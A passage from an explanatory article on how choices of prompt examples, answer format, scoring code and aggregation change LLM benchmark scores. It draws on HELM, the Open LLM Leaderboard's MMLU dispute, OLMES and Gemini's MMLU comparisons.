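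They found two biases behind such swings. The first is towards the most common label among the examples. One example can therefore be worse than none, because the model often just repeats its label. On DBPedia, a task with 14 topics, mean accuracy fell from 36.0% with no example to 25.9% with one. The second bias is towards the last label, and it can be stronger than the first. After three positive reviews followed by one negative review, GPT-3 labelled nearly 90% of the test reviews negative, although half of them were positive.

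The same thing happens when the answers are not labels. In a test of factual knowledge with four examples, half of GPT-3's answers repeated an answer from the examples, although only a quarter of the correct answers appeared there. The model overused the answer from the fourth example about twice as much as the one from the first.

In these cases, the model often can tell good reviews from bad ones but draws the line in the wrong place. With one particular prompt, GPT-3 gave "positive" too high a probability across the board. Zhao and colleagues found that it would have been right 94% of the time if it had answered "positive" only above a probability of 68%, instead of the usual 50%. Their remedy is to measure the bias with an input that has no content, such as "N/A", and to divide it out:

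adjusted score of a label = p(label given the item) / p(label given "N/A").

After two example reviews, one negative and one positive, GPT-3 gave "N/A" a 61.8% probability of being positive. Suppose it then gives a real review a 58% probability of being positive. Dividing each label's probability by its probability for "N/A" gives 0.58/0.618 = 0.94 for "positive" and 0.42/0.382 = 1.10 for "negative", so the answer changes to "negative". This correction raised average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points. Like probability scoring, it doesn't work for most commercial chatbots.

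HELM's rule of covering all labels prevents the worst case, in which all five examples have the same label, but it can't prevent a three-to-two split. If the procedure returns to the most common label after covering every label, that label gets the extra example in all three draws, and averaging over the draws doesn't remove the imbalance.

Even when every model gets the same examples, an order that works well for one model can work badly for another. In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) tried four SST-2 examples, two per label, in all 24 possible orders on several sizes of GPT-2 and GPT-3. One order gave 88.7% accuracy on the largest GPT-2 and 51.6% on the next largest. They also ranked the 24 orders by score for each model. The rank correlation between the GPT-3 versions with 2.7 and 175 billion parameters was 0.05, so knowing the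 best order for one is practically no help in finding the best order for the other.

On some tasks, the larger model's scores varied less. The standard deviation on SST-2 was 10.7 points for the GPT-3 with 2.7 billion parameters and 0.6 for the one with 175 billion. But on Subj, where the model has to separate opinions from statements of fact, the larger model's standard deviation was still 7.3 points.

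This weakens the case for identical examples. One might hope that a bad draw would hurt all models about equally and so leave the differences between them intact. On Lu and colleagues' evidence it doesn't. If each model's score has a standard deviation of σ across draws, and ρ is the correlation between the two models' scores, the gap between the models has a standard deviation of

σ√(2(1 − ρ)).

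The draw would have no effect on the gap if ρ were 1, but with ρ = 0.05 the gap varies by almost 1.4σ, more than either score does alone. The evaluator has to repeat the test with several draws and orders of the examples, whether or not the models share them.

### Examples and newer models

Scores now vary less with the choice and order of examples. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*, tested 14 open models with up to 27 billion parameters, along with GPT-5-nano, a small commercial model from OpenAI. For each task they drew ten sets of examples and put each set in ten orders. The standard deviation of the scores averaged 2.0 points when the order changed and 2.25 when the examples changed. Scores generally varied a little less for the larger models, but not for GPT-5-nano, which had a standard deviation of 2.3 points when the order changed.

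If each model's score varies by two points with the order of the examples, and the correlation between models is still as low as Lu and colleagues found, the gap between two models would vary by about 2.7 points. Many published leads are smaller than that. Li and colleagues could find a good order for a given task by testing candidates on a few hundred development items. But the best order for one mathematics dataset was no better than a random order on another, so there is no good order to standardise on across tasks.

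The biases found in 2021 persist, at least in smaller models. In *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?*, Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis (2026) asked five small open models whether one sentence follows from another. For most of them, the label of a single example significantly changed the results. *SMMILE* (2025) found the bias towards the last example in models that read both images and text, tested on medical questions.

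In *TextReasoningBench* (2026), four examples typically improved GPT-5.2's results by 1% to 3%. On SST-2, its macro F1 rose from 95.3 to 96.2. Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, often gained more than 10%, although it lost 4% on one question-classification task. *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (Krazius, Schlippe and Libbrecht, 2026) tested GPT-4o-mini with up to 300 examples in the prompt. The model's average over six tasks was 74.5% with no examples, 76.9% with 100, 77.8% with 200 and 76.9% with 300. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage, it did slightly worse with 100, 200 or 300 examples than with none.

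A fixed set of examples therefore helps weaker models more than stronger ones, which narrows the gap between them and can even reverse their ranking. In *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave GSM8K's grade-school mathematics problems to three small models from 2024. Mathstral specialises in mathematics, Llama 3.1 8B is a general model, and Qwen2.5 7B is a general model with extra strength in reasoning. The results are percentages averaged over ten runs.

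| Prompt | Mathstral | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The problem alone | 83.8 | 67.3 | 88.6 |
| The problem and "Let's think step by step" | 86.1 | 81.4 | 90.9 |
| Eight examples from the dataset | 73.0 | 79.8 | 86.4 |
| Eight examples the model solved itself | 83.3 | 75.8 | 89.4 |

Mathstral leads Llama by 16.5 points when the prompt contains only the problem, but trails it by almost 7 when the prompt also includes eight examples from the dataset. Both comparisons are standardised. Pushkin and colleagues think the examples distract Mathstral by making it copy someone else's way of writing out a solution. The last row supports this explanation, because Mathstral's loss nearly disappears when the examples are its own solutions. Llama tends to answer first and reason afterwards, so it gains from any prompt that makes it work through the steps.

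Examples also teach the model the answer format, and knowing the format can be mistaken for ability. GSM8K's solutions end with four hash signs and the final number, and one common extraction rule searches for exactly that. With this rule and one example in the prompt, Qwen scored 3.0% and Mathstral scored 60.8%, so Mathstral appeared to be much better. When Pushkin and colleagues instead asked Qwen to state its final number, it scored 86.9%. With sixteen examples, Qwen scored 81.1% under the search rule and 84.5% when asked for its final number, because it had mostly learned to write the hash signs.

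*Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) similarly found that, for strong models, worked examples mainly align the output format and mostly fail to beat a prompt without examples. HELM's five examples made sense for the models of 2022, some of which could do nothing useful without examples. For models that follow instructions well, a clear statement of the required format is probably the safer default. The evidence on the largest models is thin, though, and Li and colleagues could not afford to test the full-size GPT-5.

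### Rerunning MMLU with the same five examples

*Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (Mai and Liang, 2024) applied the HELM approach to a single benchmark. Developers were all reporting MMLU scores, but they often didn't give their prompts, and they sometimes used different methods for the two models they were comparing, as Google had done with Gemini and GPT-4. The existing leaderboard in *HELM Lite* (Liang, Mai and colleagues, 2023), a lighter successor to the original HELM benchmark, covered only five of MMLU's 57 subjects.

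Mai and Liang ran 25 models on every test question in all 57 MMLU subjects. Each subject had its own five examples, which were the same for every model. The models had to write the letter of their answer, whereas the original MMLU code compares the probabilities of the letters. Mai and Liang's scores ranged from 5.0 points below the developers' own scores to 1.8 points above them. The differences depend strongly on whether the model is closed or has open weights, which anyone can download.

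| Model | Developer's figure | HELM | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 86.8 | 84.6 | −2.2 |
| GPT-4 | 86.4 | 82.4 | −4.0 |
| PaLM 2 Unicorn | 81.2 | 78.6 | −2.6 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 79.0 | 75.9 | −3.1 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 75.2 | 73.8 | −1.4 |
| Claude 2.1 | 78.5 | 73.5 | −5.0 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 71.8 | 70.0 | −1.8 |
| Claude Instant | 73.4 | 68.8 | −4.6 |
| Average of these 8 closed models | 79.0 | 76.0 | −3.1 |
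| Average of the 17 open-weight models | 64.2 | 64.7 | +0.5 |

All eight closed models lose points. Of the 17 open-weight models, 13 gain slightly, three lose 0.2 points or less, and only Mistral 7B loses more, dropping 3.5 points. With 14,000 questions, chance can't explain this pattern.

Some rankings change as a result. Claude 2.1 led Mixtral 8x22B, an open-weight model, by 78.5% to 77.6% in the developers' figures, but Mixtral leads by 77.8% to 73.5% in the rerun. Llama 3 70B also overtakes PaLM 2 Unicorn. Using the developers' figures would have biased the comparison toward the closed models by about 3.6 points on average.

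One likely reason is that the developers of closed models used prompts that suited their models better. Mai and Liang complain that many papers don't describe their prompts well enough for anyone to recreate them. Another likely reason is that the models differed, because OpenAI and Google had tested internal versions of GPT-4 and PaLM 2 that outsiders can't use. Open-weight models avoid this second problem because everybody runs the same files.

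The answer format may also matter. A model with little training in conversation will tend to continue the pattern of the five examples and write a single letter, while one with a lot of such training may start a sentence. That would lower the closed models' scores more, since all of them were commercial products. Developers may also tend to publish their most flattering figure. Developers of open and closed models are both tempted to do this, but anybody can rerun an open-weight model, so others would soon discover an inflated score for one.

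The scores alone can't separate these explanations. But HELM publishes every prompt and reply, so counting how often each model failed to give a usable letter would be easy and would at least settle how much the format contributed.

### Why Claude could not have the same prompt

Mai and Liang had to rewrite HELM's standard prompt for Claude 2. Anthropic's interface returned an error for the original prompt because it accepted only requests that followed a set layout of turns between a human and an assistant.

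Claude 3 accepted the standard prompt but replied in full sentences instead of single letters like those in the examples, so Mai and Liang added the instruction "Answer with only a single letter." They could have kept the prompt identical and marked the sentences wrong, but then the score would not have measured Claude's knowledge of law or chemistry. They could also have added the instruction for every model, which would have kept the wording identical but required rerunning the other models. Or they could have left the prompt alone and written a rule to extract the letter from the sentence.

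The exceptions don't explain why the closed models lost points. The three closed models that got the standard prompt lost 2.8 points on average, almost as much as the five Claude models, which lost 3.3.

### Combining the tasks

HELM's 16 core tasks use different metrics, such as accuracy for MMLU and word overlap with a reference for summaries. Averaging these numbers makes little sense, so Liang and colleagues ranked the models by mean win rate. On each task, a model's win rate is the share of the other models that it beats. With n models and m tasks,

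mean win rate of A = (1/m) × Σ (number of models A beats on the task) / (n − 1),

where the sum runs over the tasks. The best model of 2022, OpenAI's text-davinci-002, won more than 90% of its comparisons for accuracy.

Mean win rate puts all tasks on one scale, but it ignores margins, so a lead of 0.1 points counts as much as a lead of 30. The order of two models can also depend on which other models are in the table. If A and B are the only models, and A beats B on the first two of three tasks but loses the third, A leads by 0.67 to 0.33. If the table also includes C and D, which are worse than both on the first two tasks and fall between B and A on the third, B leads by 0.78 to 0.67.

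| Model | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Win rate, A and B only | Win rate, all four | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 80 | 60 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 73.3 |
| B | 75 | 75 | 66 | 0.33 | 0.78 | 72.0 |
| C | 60 | 60 | 64 | – | 0.44 | 61.3 |
| D | 55 | 55 | 62 | – | 0.11 | 57.3 |

A still wins all its comparisons on the first two tasks and none on the third, so its average is 0.67. B now beats two of the three other models on the first two tasks and all three on the last, so its average is (2/3 + 2/3 + 1)/3 = 0.78. B takes the lead, although A's and B's scores have not changed and neither added model is a serious rival. In a table of 30 models, adding two will rarely distort the ranking this much, but a developer who enters five sizes of the same model could well change the order of two close competitors.

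Scoring by win rate also gives developers more to gain from cheating. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) points out that a developer who trains a model on one of the datasets can raise that model's win rate and lower that of every rival it overtakes on that dataset.

HELM's more recent leaderboards rank by mean score instead. Stanford CRFM reports its Arabic results this way, and the general capabilities leaderboard averages five benchmarks, including GPQA and a harder version of MMLU. A model's mean depends only on its own scores, so in the example A stays ahead of B whichever other models are in the table. The mean is also biased, because a task influences the ranking more when the models' scores on it are further apart.

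It can also hide a serious weakness. *Position* (2026) reranked the 22 models on the capabilities leaderboard by their weakest result. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from fifth place to twelfth because it scored only 0.28 on a set of olympiad-level mathematics problems. Such a ranking is useful for somebody who needs a model without weak spots, but it mostly reflects whichever benchmark is hardest. Publishing the score for each task, as HELM does, lets readers choose for themselves.

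Drawing the few-shot examples repeatedly has become less standard. In Stanford CRFM's *Reproducing Leaderboards*, the template command for rerunning a leaderboard keeps the cap of 1,000 items but sets the number of draws to one, so running it unchanged won't show how much the choice of examples affected the result. According to Stanford CRFM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, volunteers have maintained HELM since 1 June 2026, and its leaderboards remain online but will get no new evaluations.

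## MMLU scored by three different programs

In 2023, Hugging Face ran the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking that tested open-weight models with the same evaluation code. The leaderboard gave LLaMA-65B, the largest of Meta's first LLaMA models, 48.8% on MMLU. Users noticed that Meta had published a much higher score, and the code written by MMLU's creators gave 63.6%. With 14,000 questions, the standard error is about 0.4 points, so chance can't explain the 15-point gap.

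Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* describes how the company ran eight models through three programs: the original MMLU code, HELM's MMLU test, and the leaderboard's program. The leaderboard's program was a January 2023 version of lm-evaluation-harness, which the non-profit EleutherAI maintains. All three programs put the same five solved examples before a question, though their order could differ.

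| | Original code | HELM | EleutherAI harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening line that names the subject | yes | yes, with an extra space | no |
| "Question:" before the question | no | yes | yes |
| "Choices:" before the options | no | no | yes |
| What counts as the model's answer | the most probable of the four letters | the letter the model writes | the most probable full answer, letter and text |

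### One question under three rules

One MMLU question asks how glucose gets into a muscle cell, and the right answer is A. Suppose a model has read the prompt up to the final "Answer:" and gives the probabilities below. The numbers are made up, and the logarithms are natural.

| Option | Probability of the letter | Log-probability of the full answer | Tokens | Log-probability per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
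| A. via protein transporters called GLUT4 | 20% | −4.8 | 12 | −0.40 |
| B. only in the presence of insulin | 12% | −5.4 | 10 | −0.54 |
| C. via hexokinase | 10% | −4.0 | 8 | −0.50 |
| D. via monocarbylic acid transporters | 5% | −7.2 | 12 | −0.60 |

Suppose also that the most probable next token overall is "Glucose", at 30%, because this model tends to reply in full sentences.

The original code compares only the probabilities of the four letters. A, the correct answer, is the most probable, so the model gets the point. HELM has the model generate text, and the model writes "Glucose" instead of the letter A, so it gets no point. The EleutherAI harness compares the probabilities of the full answers. C has a log-probability of −4.0, which is a probability of 1.8%, while A has only 0.8%, so the harness records C and the model again gets no point.

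HELM's rule is stricter than the original. If the model writes the right letter, that letter was its most probable token overall, and so also the most probable of the four. With identical prompts, a model can't score higher under HELM's rule. Hugging Face worried that the original rule helps weak models too much, since it ignores everything they might have written except the four letters. The five examples reduce the difference between the two scores by showing the model that a letter comes after "Answer:".

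### Falcon ahead, Falcon behind

These are the scores of all eight models, in percent:

| Model | EleutherAI harness | HELM | Original code |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 48.8 | 63.7 | 63.6 |
| LLaMA-30B | 45.7 | 58.3 | 58.4 |
| Falcon-40B | 52.7 | 57.1 | 55.8 |
| LLaMA-13B | 37.7 | 47.1 | 47.0 |
| LLaMA-7B | 34.2 | 33.9 | 35.1 |
| Falcon-7B | 35.0 | 27.8 | 25.4 |
| RedPajama-INCITE-7B | 34.0 | 27.5 | 26.9 |
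| GPT-NeoX-20B | 33.3 | 25.6 | 26.2 |

Falcon-40B scores 3.9 points higher than LLaMA-65B on MMLU under the EleutherAI harness but 7.8 points lower under the original code, where it also falls behind the smaller LLaMA-30B.

HELM and the original code differ by at most 2.4 points on every model. Falcon-40B scores 1.3 points higher with HELM. HELM's stricter rule can't have caused that increase, so it must come from the prompt or some other detail. The differences are much larger under the harness, where the strong models lose many points and the weakest ones gain.

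The weak models gain because answering with a letter is a separate skill. Biderman and colleagues examined GPT-NeoX-20B's output and found that it failed to follow the lettered format. On ARC-Easy, a set of simple science questions, it scored 72.4% with the cloze format and 26.5% with letters. They note that if letters had been the standard from the start, researchers might have concluded that the model's training data was worthless.

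Part of LLaMA's low score came from a fault in the harness. Users in Hugging Face's public discussion thread *Issue with LLAMA MMLU results* traced it to the way the harness turned the prompt and answer into tokens. Biderman and colleagues explain that a program may tokenize the prompt and answer separately and then join the results, even though tokenizing the whole text at once could give different tokens. The program then measures the probability of a sequence that was rare in the model's training data. One user in the thread estimated that a corrected version raised the scores of LLaMA-based models by about 5 points on average.

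The scoring rule probably lowered LLaMA-65B's score at least as much as the fault did. Biderman and colleagues later scored MMLU in two ways within a single, newer version of the harness, without examples. Mixtral 8x7B got 67.1% when the program compared letters and 59.7% when it compared the text of the answers. Mistral-7B got 58.6% and 48.3%. Falcon-7B scored lower with letters (25.4%) than with text (29.1%). None of these models is LLaMA-65B, but the results suggest that the rule alone can lower a strong model's score by 7 to 10 points.

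Contributors to the harness changed its MMLU test to match the original code, and Hugging Face corrected the leaderboard. The company had also considered choosing whichever program gave the highest average, to bring out as much of each model's ability as possible, and thought this would favour the original code. But in Hugging Face's table, HELM's average is 42.6% and the original code's is 42.3%, so that criterion barely separates the two.

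### Correcting for the length of an answer

To compare full answers, a program needs the probability of several tokens in a row. The model gives each token a probability that depends on everything before it, and the probability of the whole answer is the product. Programs add up logarithms instead, since a long product soon becomes too small to store accurately. For an answer a with tokens a₁ to aₙ after a prompt q,

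log P(a | q) = Σ log P(aᵢ | q, a₁, …, aᵢ₋₁).

No logarithm in this sum is above zero, so an extra token can never raise the total, and short answers have an advantage. The usual correction is to divide by the length:

score(a) = log P(a | q) / n.

In the glucose example, C has the highest raw sum because it has only 8 tokens. Dividing each sum by its number of tokens gives −0.40 for A and −0.50 for C, so the model gets the point. The harness could score with or without this correction.

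Some programs divide by the number of characters or bytes instead. Biderman and colleagues prefer bytes because models split text into tokens differently. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) reply in *OLMES* that the correction is only used to rank options within one model, which always splits text the same way. That is true, but two models can split the options differently, and then the same formula favours different options for each model.

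Scoring answers by log probability per character can be misleading when the answers are short. Suppose a model gives "no" a probability of 50% and "yes" 45%. Dividing the logarithm of each probability by the number of letters in the word gives −0.35 for "no" and −0.27 for "yes", so the answer changes to "yes" only because the word is longer.

Length is also not the only reason why an answer may be improbable. "Whirlpool bath" is a rarer phrase than "bathtub", whatever the question. One can divide this out as Zhao and colleagues did for labels, with the bare prompt "Answer:" in place of "N/A". In logarithms,

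score(a) = log P(a | q) − log P(a | "Answer:").

Gu and colleagues tried these methods on 15 models and picked one for each benchmark. On every benchmark, using their pick instead of each model's best method lowered scores by an average of 1.1 points or less. The choice among these methods therefore matters much less than the choice between letters and full answers.

### When the provider returns only text

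Both the original code and the harness require the probability that the model assigns to an answer supplied by the evaluator, even one the model would never write. This is easy to get from an open-weight model, because one pass through the model yields the probability of every possible token at every position. It is often impossible with a commercial chatbot, because many providers withhold the probabilities or severely limit access to them. A short list of the most likely next tokens might include the four letters, but it wouldn't give the probability of "C. via hexokinase". Providers may well restrict access for commercial reasons, since detailed probabilities would help a competitor imitate the model.

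The remaining approach, HELM's, is to score the text the model writes. With free text, this raises what Biderman and colleagues call the Key Problem. People can express one idea in many ways, so the scorer has to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. The best automatic tools for this are language models, the same kind of system being tested.

If the glucose question had no options, a program that counts matching words would score the wrong reply "Via protein transporters called GLUT2" above the correct reply "GLUT4 carries it across the membrane." The wrong reply shares all but one word with the reference answer, while the correct one shares only one. A second language model could grade the replies instead, but it makes mistakes too. Human experts do better, but they are slow and expensive, and they can also be biased.

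Multiple-choice tests like MMLU avoid the problem by allowing only four answers. In a few other cases, a program can check an answer directly, such as by running code that the model wrote. But Biderman and colleagues cite research in which probability scoring and written answers give different results on multiple-choice questions, so a model's score under one method may be a poor guide to how it does in conversation.

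### Shared code and its faults

The programs behind LLaMA's two scores differed more in how they scored answers than in their prompts, so publishing the prompts would not have been enough to explain the gap. Biderman and colleagues therefore ask researchers to release their exact evaluation code or, failing that, to describe their method in full, including how the program extracts answers. Many researchers now name a task and a version of lm-evaluation-harness, which lets others run the same test.

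When common practices conflict, the maintainers of the harness give priority to the practice that developers of large models agree on, because outsiders often can't run those models and have to copy the developers' method to get comparable numbers. But this gives model developers a say in how others test their products.

The Open LLM Leaderboard used one fixed version of the harness for every model. Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* reports that the harness kept changing, and people with newer versions got scores that didn't match the leaderboard's. The fixed version also had a fault in its test of the GSM8K mathematics problems. It ended every model's reply at the first colon, so a model that introduced its working with a colon was cut off before the answer. Some models, mostly from the Chinese company 01.AI, scored zero on GSM8K and later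 did decently on a much harder mathematics test.

Shared code also gives developers a fixed target to tune their models to. Biderman and colleagues report that some people fine-tuned models to match the leaderboard's format, down to the separators in particular versions of the harness. But because the code was public, ordinary users could find the LLaMA fault, and one correction fixed the scores of all the affected models. If the code had been private, the difference between Meta's figure and the leaderboard's would probably have remained unexplained.

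### OLMES, a proposed standard

Gu and colleagues, most of them at the Allen Institute for AI, also found conflicting scores for the same models on ARC-Challenge, the harder part of ARC. Hugging Face's leaderboard gave Llama 2 13B 59.4% and Llama 3 8B 60.2%, nearly a tie. Meta reported 67.6% and 78.6%. Both included 25 examples in the prompt, but the leaderboard used the cloze format, while Meta had the models choose among lettered answers.

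OLMES, the Open Language Model Evaluation Standard, standardizes scoring on ten multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU, ARC and HellaSwag. It specifies the exact prompts, including a space before each option letter so that the letter is the same token in the list and in the answer. For each benchmark, it also prescribes five hand-picked examples that cover the possible answers evenly, and one correction for answer length or rarity. For MMLU, OLMES averages over the 57 subjects instead of over all questions.

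OLMES's most unusual rule is to run every model with both cloze and lettered prompts and keep the higher score. Gu and colleagues derived this rule from results on 15 base models, which have learned to continue text but have not been trained in conversation. On ARC-Challenge, the eight weakest models scored close to chance with lettered prompts and clearly better with cloze, while Llama 3 70B scored 93.7% with letters and only 69.0% with cloze. Gu and colleagues also followed one of Ai2's own models through its training. Its lettered MMLU score stayed at chance for about the first 400 billion tokens of text, while its cloze score was already informative. Later the lettered score overtook the cloze score.

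This is a small best-effort comparison in which every model gets the same two attempts. Taking the higher of the two test scores inflates the result, but by at most about 0.7 points on average with 1,000 items and an accuracy near 80%, and probably by less because both attempts use the same items. A bigger drawback is that a gap between two models can partly reflect a difference in format. For example, Llama 2 7B scored 54.2% on ARC-Challenge in the cloze format, and Llama 2 13B scored 67.3% in the lettered format.

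Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Models Know Models Best*, object that keeping the better score records the difference between formats without explaining it. Across the 22 models they tested without examples, the average MMLU score was 63.6% with letters and 40.1% with cloze, while the average HellaSwag score was 34.4% with letters and 70.8% with cloze. They attribute this reversal to the kind of task. HellaSwag requires a continuation, which is what language models learn to produce in training, whereas a "which of the following" question makes little sense unless the model can see the options. If they are right, an evaluator can choose the format for each benchmark in advance, at least for models that have learned to answer with letters.

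### OLMES in 2025 and 2026

*Olmo 3* (2025), Ai2's report on its models of that name, scores answer letters for ARC and MMLU and the text of the endings for HellaSwag. For very small models, it measures the probability the model assigns to the correct answer instead of whether the model picks it. OLMES had sampled 1,000 items from most of the large benchmarks, on the grounds that other sources of variation matter more. Ai2 has since found those samples too noisy and now uses full test sets where it can. It also dropped the yes-or-no benchmark BoolQ because models kept switching between mostly giving the more common answer and mostly giving the less common one.

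In June 2026 Ai2 released a successor that builds on OLMES, according to Ai2's *olmo-eval* (2026). The successor reports a standard error with every score, compares two models question by question, and supports tests in which the model uses tools or takes several turns.

The original standard did not cover chatbots. It left answer extraction and how to divide a prompt into chat messages for later work. The OLMES software now covers more than the 2024 paper, and researchers use it outside Ai2's own model reports. *Native Reasoning Models* (2026), for example, uses it for nine benchmarks, including mathematics and coding.

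*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) uses OLMES to compare their small model Open-1B with Ai2's OLMo 2 1B. When they ran the shared code on Ai2's model, they got exactly the MMLU score that Ai2 had published, 26.9%. But Open-1B scored higher on ARC-Challenge, 36.2% to 26.1%, which is puzzling because OLMo 2 had ten times as much training text and is well ahead on the average of the ten OLMES benchmarks, 61.5% to 50.1%. The format probably explains this. Donaghy and colleagues kept the better of the two formats for Open-1B, whereas the 26.1% comes from Ai2's report and looks like a lettered score, since it is about what guessing would yield. An older Ai2 model of the same size scored 25.3% on ARC-Challenge with letters and 38.6% with cloze.

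## Gemini against GPT in the developer's test and an independent one

When Google introduced its Gemini models in December 2023, it announced that the largest, Gemini Ultra, had scored 90.0% on MMLU, compared with 86.4% for OpenAI's GPT-4. MMLU's creators estimated human expert accuracy at 89.8%, so Google could also call Ultra the first model to exceed it. Mai and Liang point out that this was not a controlled comparison. GPT-4 was given five solved examples and answered each question once, while Ultra wrote out its reasoning 32 times per question and a rule then chose among the answers.

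Google's technical report, *Gemini* (2023), contains the figures for a fairer comparison of Gemini and GPT-4. Google took GPT-4's score of 86.4% from OpenAI, but Google itself ran the 32-answer test on GPT-4.

| How the model answers | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Five examples, one answer | 83.7 | 86.4 |
| The most probable answer, without written reasoning | 84.0 | 84.2 |
| Majority vote of 32 reasoned answers | 85.0 | 87.3 |
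| Majority vote if it is clear enough, otherwise the most probable answer | 90.0 | 87.3 |

GPT-4 leads by 2.7 points with five examples, and Ultra leads by the same margin with the method in the last row. Each row uses the same method for both models, so an evaluator could publish either result as a standardised comparison. The 3.6-point lead in the announcement compares Ultra's score in the last row with GPT-4's in the first.

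The report calls the last method uncertainty routing. Suppose the rule requires 60% agreement. If 24 of the 32 answers are B, the model is marked on B. If 14 are B, 10 are C and 8 are A, no answer reaches 60%, so the model is marked on the answer it gives when it doesn't reason in writing. Google chose the required level of agreement using the validation split, so it did not tune the rule on test questions.

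Voting alone raises Ultra's score by only one point, and the routing rule adds another five. The rule changes the outcome only on questions where the votes are split, so Ultra's direct answer must have been right on about 700 more of those questions than its majority vote, which is a strange and rather specific weakness. GPT-4 gains nothing from the rule. Google presumably settled on this method because it suited Ultra, and nothing in the report suggests that anyone searched as hard for one that suited GPT-4.

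The first row is more useful for someone who asks a question once and reads the reply. The last row shows how much knowledge a user can get from a model by having it answer every question about thirty times.

Other rows in Google's launch table also mix methods. On the GSM8K mathematics problems, Ultra's 94.4% comes from a vote among 32 answers. Google compares this with a 92% that it attributes to "the same prompting technique", but the table lists GPT-4's 92.0% as a result with five worked examples after fine-tuning. On HellaSwag, Ultra scored 87.8% and GPT-4 95.3%. Google then trained Ultra for a hundred more steps on web text matching the benchmark's training split, after which it reached 96.0% with one example in the prompt, against 92.3% for GPT-4. To its credit, Google kept the lower score in the main table and warned that such results depend on what is in the training data.

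### Gemini Pro on ten datasets

Outsiders could not check Ultra's scores in December 2023, because Google had not yet released the model. They could test the smaller Gemini Pro, which was ahead of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 in Google's reported results. That month, a group of independent researchers gave Gemini Pro, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and the open-weight model Mixtral the same prompts on ten datasets, and published their code and the models' answers. The table shows the results from their revised study, next to Google's figures where they exist. It omits Mixtral, which mostly came last.

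| Dataset | Gemini Pro | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | Google's figures: Pro / GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, five examples | 65.2 | 67.7 | 80.5 | 71.8 / 70.0 |
| MMLU, five worked examples | 62.1 | 70.1 | 78.9 | – |
| BIG-Bench-Hard (reasoning) | 67.5 | 71.0 | 83.9 | 75.0 / 66.6 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 76.4 | 78.0 | 92.7 | 86.5 / 57.1 |
| SVAMP (mathematics) | 81.1 | 82.3 | 92.6 | – |
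| ASDIV (mathematics) | 85.3 | 86.7 | 92.7 | – |
| MAWPS (mathematics) | 96.5 | 99.2 | 98.7 | – |
| HumanEval (Python code) | 59.8 | 74.4 | 76.8 | 67.7 / 48.1 |
| ODEX (Python code) | 39.9 | 52.6 | 45.8 | – |
| FLORES-200 (translation) | 21.7 | 40.0 | 48.2 | – |
| WebArena (tasks on websites) | 7 | 9 | 15 | – |

GPT-3.5 Turbo beats Gemini Pro in every row of the independent table, while Gemini Pro wins all four comparisons that Google published. The results differ most on GSM8K, where Gemini Pro is 29 points ahead in Google's table and 1.6 points behind in the independent one. The test has about 1,300 problems, so the 1.6-point gap could easily be chance, but the 31-point swing between the two tables is too large to be explained that way.

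Much of the swing comes from the method, because Google took a vote over 32 answers per problem for Gemini Pro but used a score from a prompt with five examples for GPT-3.5. The GPT-3.5 figures may also be out of date. Google marks the scores it collected itself, and GPT-3.5's 57.1 on GSM8K and 48.1 on HumanEval are unmarked. They match the figures OpenAI published in March 2023, so they probably describe an older model than the GPT-3.5 Turbo available in December.

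Neither explanation accounts for the BIG-Bench-Hard results. Google ran GPT-3.5 on the benchmark in November 2023, giving both models three examples, and Gemini Pro scored 8.4 points higher. In the independent test, Gemini Pro scored 3.5 points lower. Differences in the wording of the examples, the extraction rule or the model version could all have contributed. The independent testers' code is public, so others can at least rule out some of these causes in the independent test.

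### Choices that identical prompts don't settle

The independent testers still had to decide how to score replies that did not fit the expected format. On MMLU, they counted an unreadable answer as wrong under one way of prompting and as "C" under the other. A default of "C" is right about a quarter of the time, so a model that gives unreadable answers to 4% of the questions gains about one point. On the mathematics problems, the usual method is to look for the phrase "The answer is" and read the number after it. All the models often gave the right number without the phrase, so the testers took the last number in the reply instead. This is more lenient, but it marks a correct answer wrong if the model then adds a remark containing another number.

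Gemini Pro also chose option D too often on multiple-choice questions. Its score therefore depends partly on how often D happens to be correct.

On WebArena, where a model has to complete tasks on simulated websites, the testers ran each model at its suggested default temperature, 0.9 for Gemini Pro and 1.0 for the GPT models. But they cut the text of each web page at the same length for every model, measured in GPT-4 Turbo's tokens.

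The prompt for this test could include a hint that some tasks may be impossible. The hint had an odd effect on Gemini Pro:

| | Gemini Pro, no hint | Gemini Pro, hint | GPT-3.5 Turbo, no hint | GPT-3.5 Turbo, hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success on all tasks | 5.2% | 7.1% | 6.4% | 8.8% |
| Success on possible tasks | 4.8% | 3.5% | 6.1% | 6.4% |

With the hint, Gemini Pro called 80.6% of the tasks impossible and GPT-3.5 Turbo called 47.7% impossible, though only 4.4% were. The hint therefore lowered Gemini Pro's score on the possible tasks, but raised its total because it got credit for most of the impossible ones. A program that declares every task impossible would score 4.4%, more than half of Gemini Pro's 7.1%. On the possible tasks, GPT-3.5 Turbo succeeded almost twice as often as Gemini Pro, a much larger difference than in the totals. The testers ran GPT-4 Turbo only without the hint,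 so its 15% comes from a different prompt than the other two figures in that row of the main table.

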